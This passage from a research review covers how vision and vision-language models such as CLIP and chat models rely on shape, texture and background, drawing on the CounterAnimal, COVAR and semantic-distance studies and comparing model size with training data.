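| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 61.0% | 28.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 52.8% | 29.6% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 48.9% | 33.7% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 41.3% | 32.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4V (preview) | 33.4% | 36.3% | 47.9% |

Most of these models favoured shape, unlike an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a shape bias of 22%. All of them were still far below the human shape bias of 96%. InstructBLIP had the highest shape bias, although InternVL gave more shape answers. GPT-4V's scores are harder to interpret because it refused to answer for about 10% of the images. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, using a larger language model did not raise shape bias.

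The preference for shape seems to come mainly from CLIP, whose larger version has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Gavrikov and colleagues' direct comparison only weakly supports their conclusion that chat models tend to use shape more than their image networks do. Of 11 chat models, five had a higher shape bias than their image network and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction.

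The language model does affect individual answers. In three chat models that the researchers examined more closely, it almost always assigned a high probability to a single category. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable in only 17.7% of cases, even though the image features contain information about both.

To see whether a user could shift the balance between shape and texture, Gavrikov and colleagues changed the question to "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". They also had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the resulting shape bias and accuracy as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68% with the neutral question, and the best prompts could lower it to 49% or raise it to 72% with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images, so the same prompts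 might have less effect on new images.

People are also hard to steer in this way. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, the participants still had a shape bias of about 70%.

### CounterAnimal: real photographs on unusual backgrounds

CLIP uses backgrounds even in tests it was not trained for. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds pictured on water but only 70.1% of those pictured on land. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds did about as well on land, at 72.6%. CLIP must have learned from other pictures to associate waterbirds with water.

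Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used real photographs instead of pasted pictures. They built their test, CounterAnimal, in four steps:

1. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed unclear photographs and those in which the animal was small or mostly hidden.
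3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. They ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group for that animal, and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The resulting dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The table shows some of the accuracies for the model used in the selection. The model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

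| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice bear (polar bear) | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Across all animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. This 30-point drop is probably an overestimate, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups based on this model's own mistakes, including any that were due to chance. For the 20 other CLIP models they tested, the drop ranged from 9 to 24 points.

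ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models between the easy and hard groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP does not always generalise better. Earlier comparisons had favoured CLIP, but they used pictures chosen to be hard for ImageNet classifiers. CounterAnimal uses pictures chosen to be hard for CLIP, so neither it nor the earlier comparisons give a neutral ranking.

Another disadvantage of real photographs is that the animal changes along with the background. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for some models, reliance on backgrounds cannot explain the whole gap.

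### Which errors come from the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how many of CLIP's errors come from the background. Their method groups similar patches of a picture into regions and hides one region at a time from the part of CLIP that summarises the picture. If hiding a region lowers the picture's similarity to the predicted class, that region supported the prediction. They call an error background-driven if the most important regions lie mainly outside an automatically drawn outline of the foreground.

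On CounterAnimal, a base-size CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors, respectively. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, a difference that explains about a tenth of the gap in error rates between the groups. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

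This method probably misses part of the background's influence. Suppose CLIP can barely distinguish two water birds and relies on the water to choose the right one. Without water it may choose the wrong one, even though all its evidence now comes from the bird. The method would not count this error as caused by the background, although the usual background would have prevented it.

Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test, COVAR, by taking 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and using an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The base-size CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that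 live by streams). Some of the average drop may come from the editing itself. COVAR can't separate that effect from the effect of the new backgrounds because, unlike the background gap, it has no comparison set of pictures edited in the same way but with fitting backgrounds.

CLIP's answers were strongly associated with the setting. For pictures with railway tracks, its most frequent predictions were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Some of these answers were reasonable because electric locomotives are one of the 33 classes, but only 3% of the pictures with tracks show that class. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track when it was large, but labelled the picture "freight car" when the elephant was small.

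Small objects were generally harder to classify. The researchers used an image generator to extend the scenery around each object, so that the object filled less of the picture. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of its errors caused by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%.

### Recognition and semantic distance

Most background tests compare matching scenes with mismatched ones. *How Far Is Too Far?* introduced a finer comparison that ranks every object by how far its class is from that of the object originally in the scene.

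The ranking uses the last layers of ten ImageNet classifiers. Each last layer has one list of weights per class, and classes that depend on similar features have similar lists. If u₁ and u₂ are the lists for two classes, their distance is:

distance = 1 − cos(u₁, u₂)

The researchers put the distances from the ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. If a scene originally contained a hen, other birds appear near the start of its ranking and unrelated objects appear later.

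They then pasted objects from 918 classes into 260 emptied scenes, making 953,862 pictures. An object's position and size did not depend on its rank. They tested 35 models, none of which was a chat model. Seventeen were convolutional networks, one was a base-size CLIP model and 17 were other vision transformers.

All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points, with an average of 14.5, from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 farthest. This comparison leaves out the initial loss from cutting and pasting, since the objects at both ends of the ranking were pasted. CLIP followed the same trend as the others.

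Two controls tested the object and the scene separately. When the researchers put the objects on backgrounds of black, white or random noise, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The models therefore got most of their evidence from the object, although cutting out the objects may have caused some of the drop. When the objects were removed from the scenes, six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong first choices were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one. CLIP got less information from the scenes alone than most of the other models.

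The objects on plain backgrounds also helped test whether distant objects were just harder to recognise. Adjusting for each cut-out's accuracy without a scene, its size and position, and the difficulty of the scene left 87% of the typical model's decline. A stricter adjustment, which gave every cut-out its own baseline, left 67%. Visible edges around the objects made almost no difference.

However, the steady decline depends on how distance is defined. It also appeared with distances from three networks that had first learned without labels, each with a simple classifier trained on its features. With distances based on the WordNet hierarchy or on how similar photographs of two classes look, average accuracy fell and then rose. One possible reason is that scene features that support "hen" also support classes with similar weights. A hen's background would then help the classifier recognize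 another bird but not an object from a distant class.

Scenes also varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell with distance in 184 of the 260 scenes and rose in the other 76. The researchers do not know why the steepest declines were mostly in natural scenes, or why accuracy rose more often in rooms, streets and other human surroundings.

In some errors, the model had detected the object but still chose the wrong class. A vision transformer combines information from image patches into a summary, which determines the class. For one transformer, the researchers computed which class each patch would predict alone. In some pictures, many patches predicted the right class but the final answer was wrong. The right class was almost always among the model's top five in these cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the model's second choice, based partly on how compactly the patches for each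 class were grouped, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. Most of the loss in accuracy at larger distances came from pictures in which few patches predicted the right class.

### Whether to credit size, data or captions

CounterAnimal can be used to compare the effects of model size and training data, because many CLIP models differ in only one of the two. In the table, B, L and bigG are increasing sizes of transformer. LAION-400M and LAION-2B contain about 400 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs. DataComp-1B is smaller than LAION-2B but more carefully filtered.

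| Image network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Better data and larger networks both helped, but five times as much data of the same kind made little difference. The larger networks are clearly better at recognising animals on unusual backgrounds, but it is less clear whether they rely less on the usual backgrounds. Among networks trained on LAION-2B, the base-size network had an error of 26.8% on easy photographs and 46.8% on hard ones, which is 1.7 times as high. The largest network had an error of 12.4% on easy photographs and 23.0% on hard ones, which is 1.9 times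 as high.

COVAR reports similar results for model size. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of the errors of OpenAI's base-size model and 17.8% of those of ViT-bigG. The larger model made fewer errors overall, so these shares correspond to 7.5% and 6.8% of all pictures. Agarwal and colleagues also credit filtered data with reducing reliance on backgrounds, but their results are mixed. Among models with 32-pixel patches, the one trained on the filtered dataset DataComp-1B had a higher share of background-driven errors (23.6%) than OpenAI's (14.0%).

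The case for captions is weaker. Wang and colleagues argue from theory that CLIP's training objective protects against shortcuts no better than ordinary training on labels. They also trained CLIP models further on pictures with artificial shortcuts, and the results agreed with the theory.

*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was better than simple classifiers trained on labels at telling real members of a class from pictures that only contained a misleading cue, and that larger CLIP models did better still. But because CLIP matches pictures to text, it did much worse than the simple classifiers when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the misleading cue was a word written in the picture.
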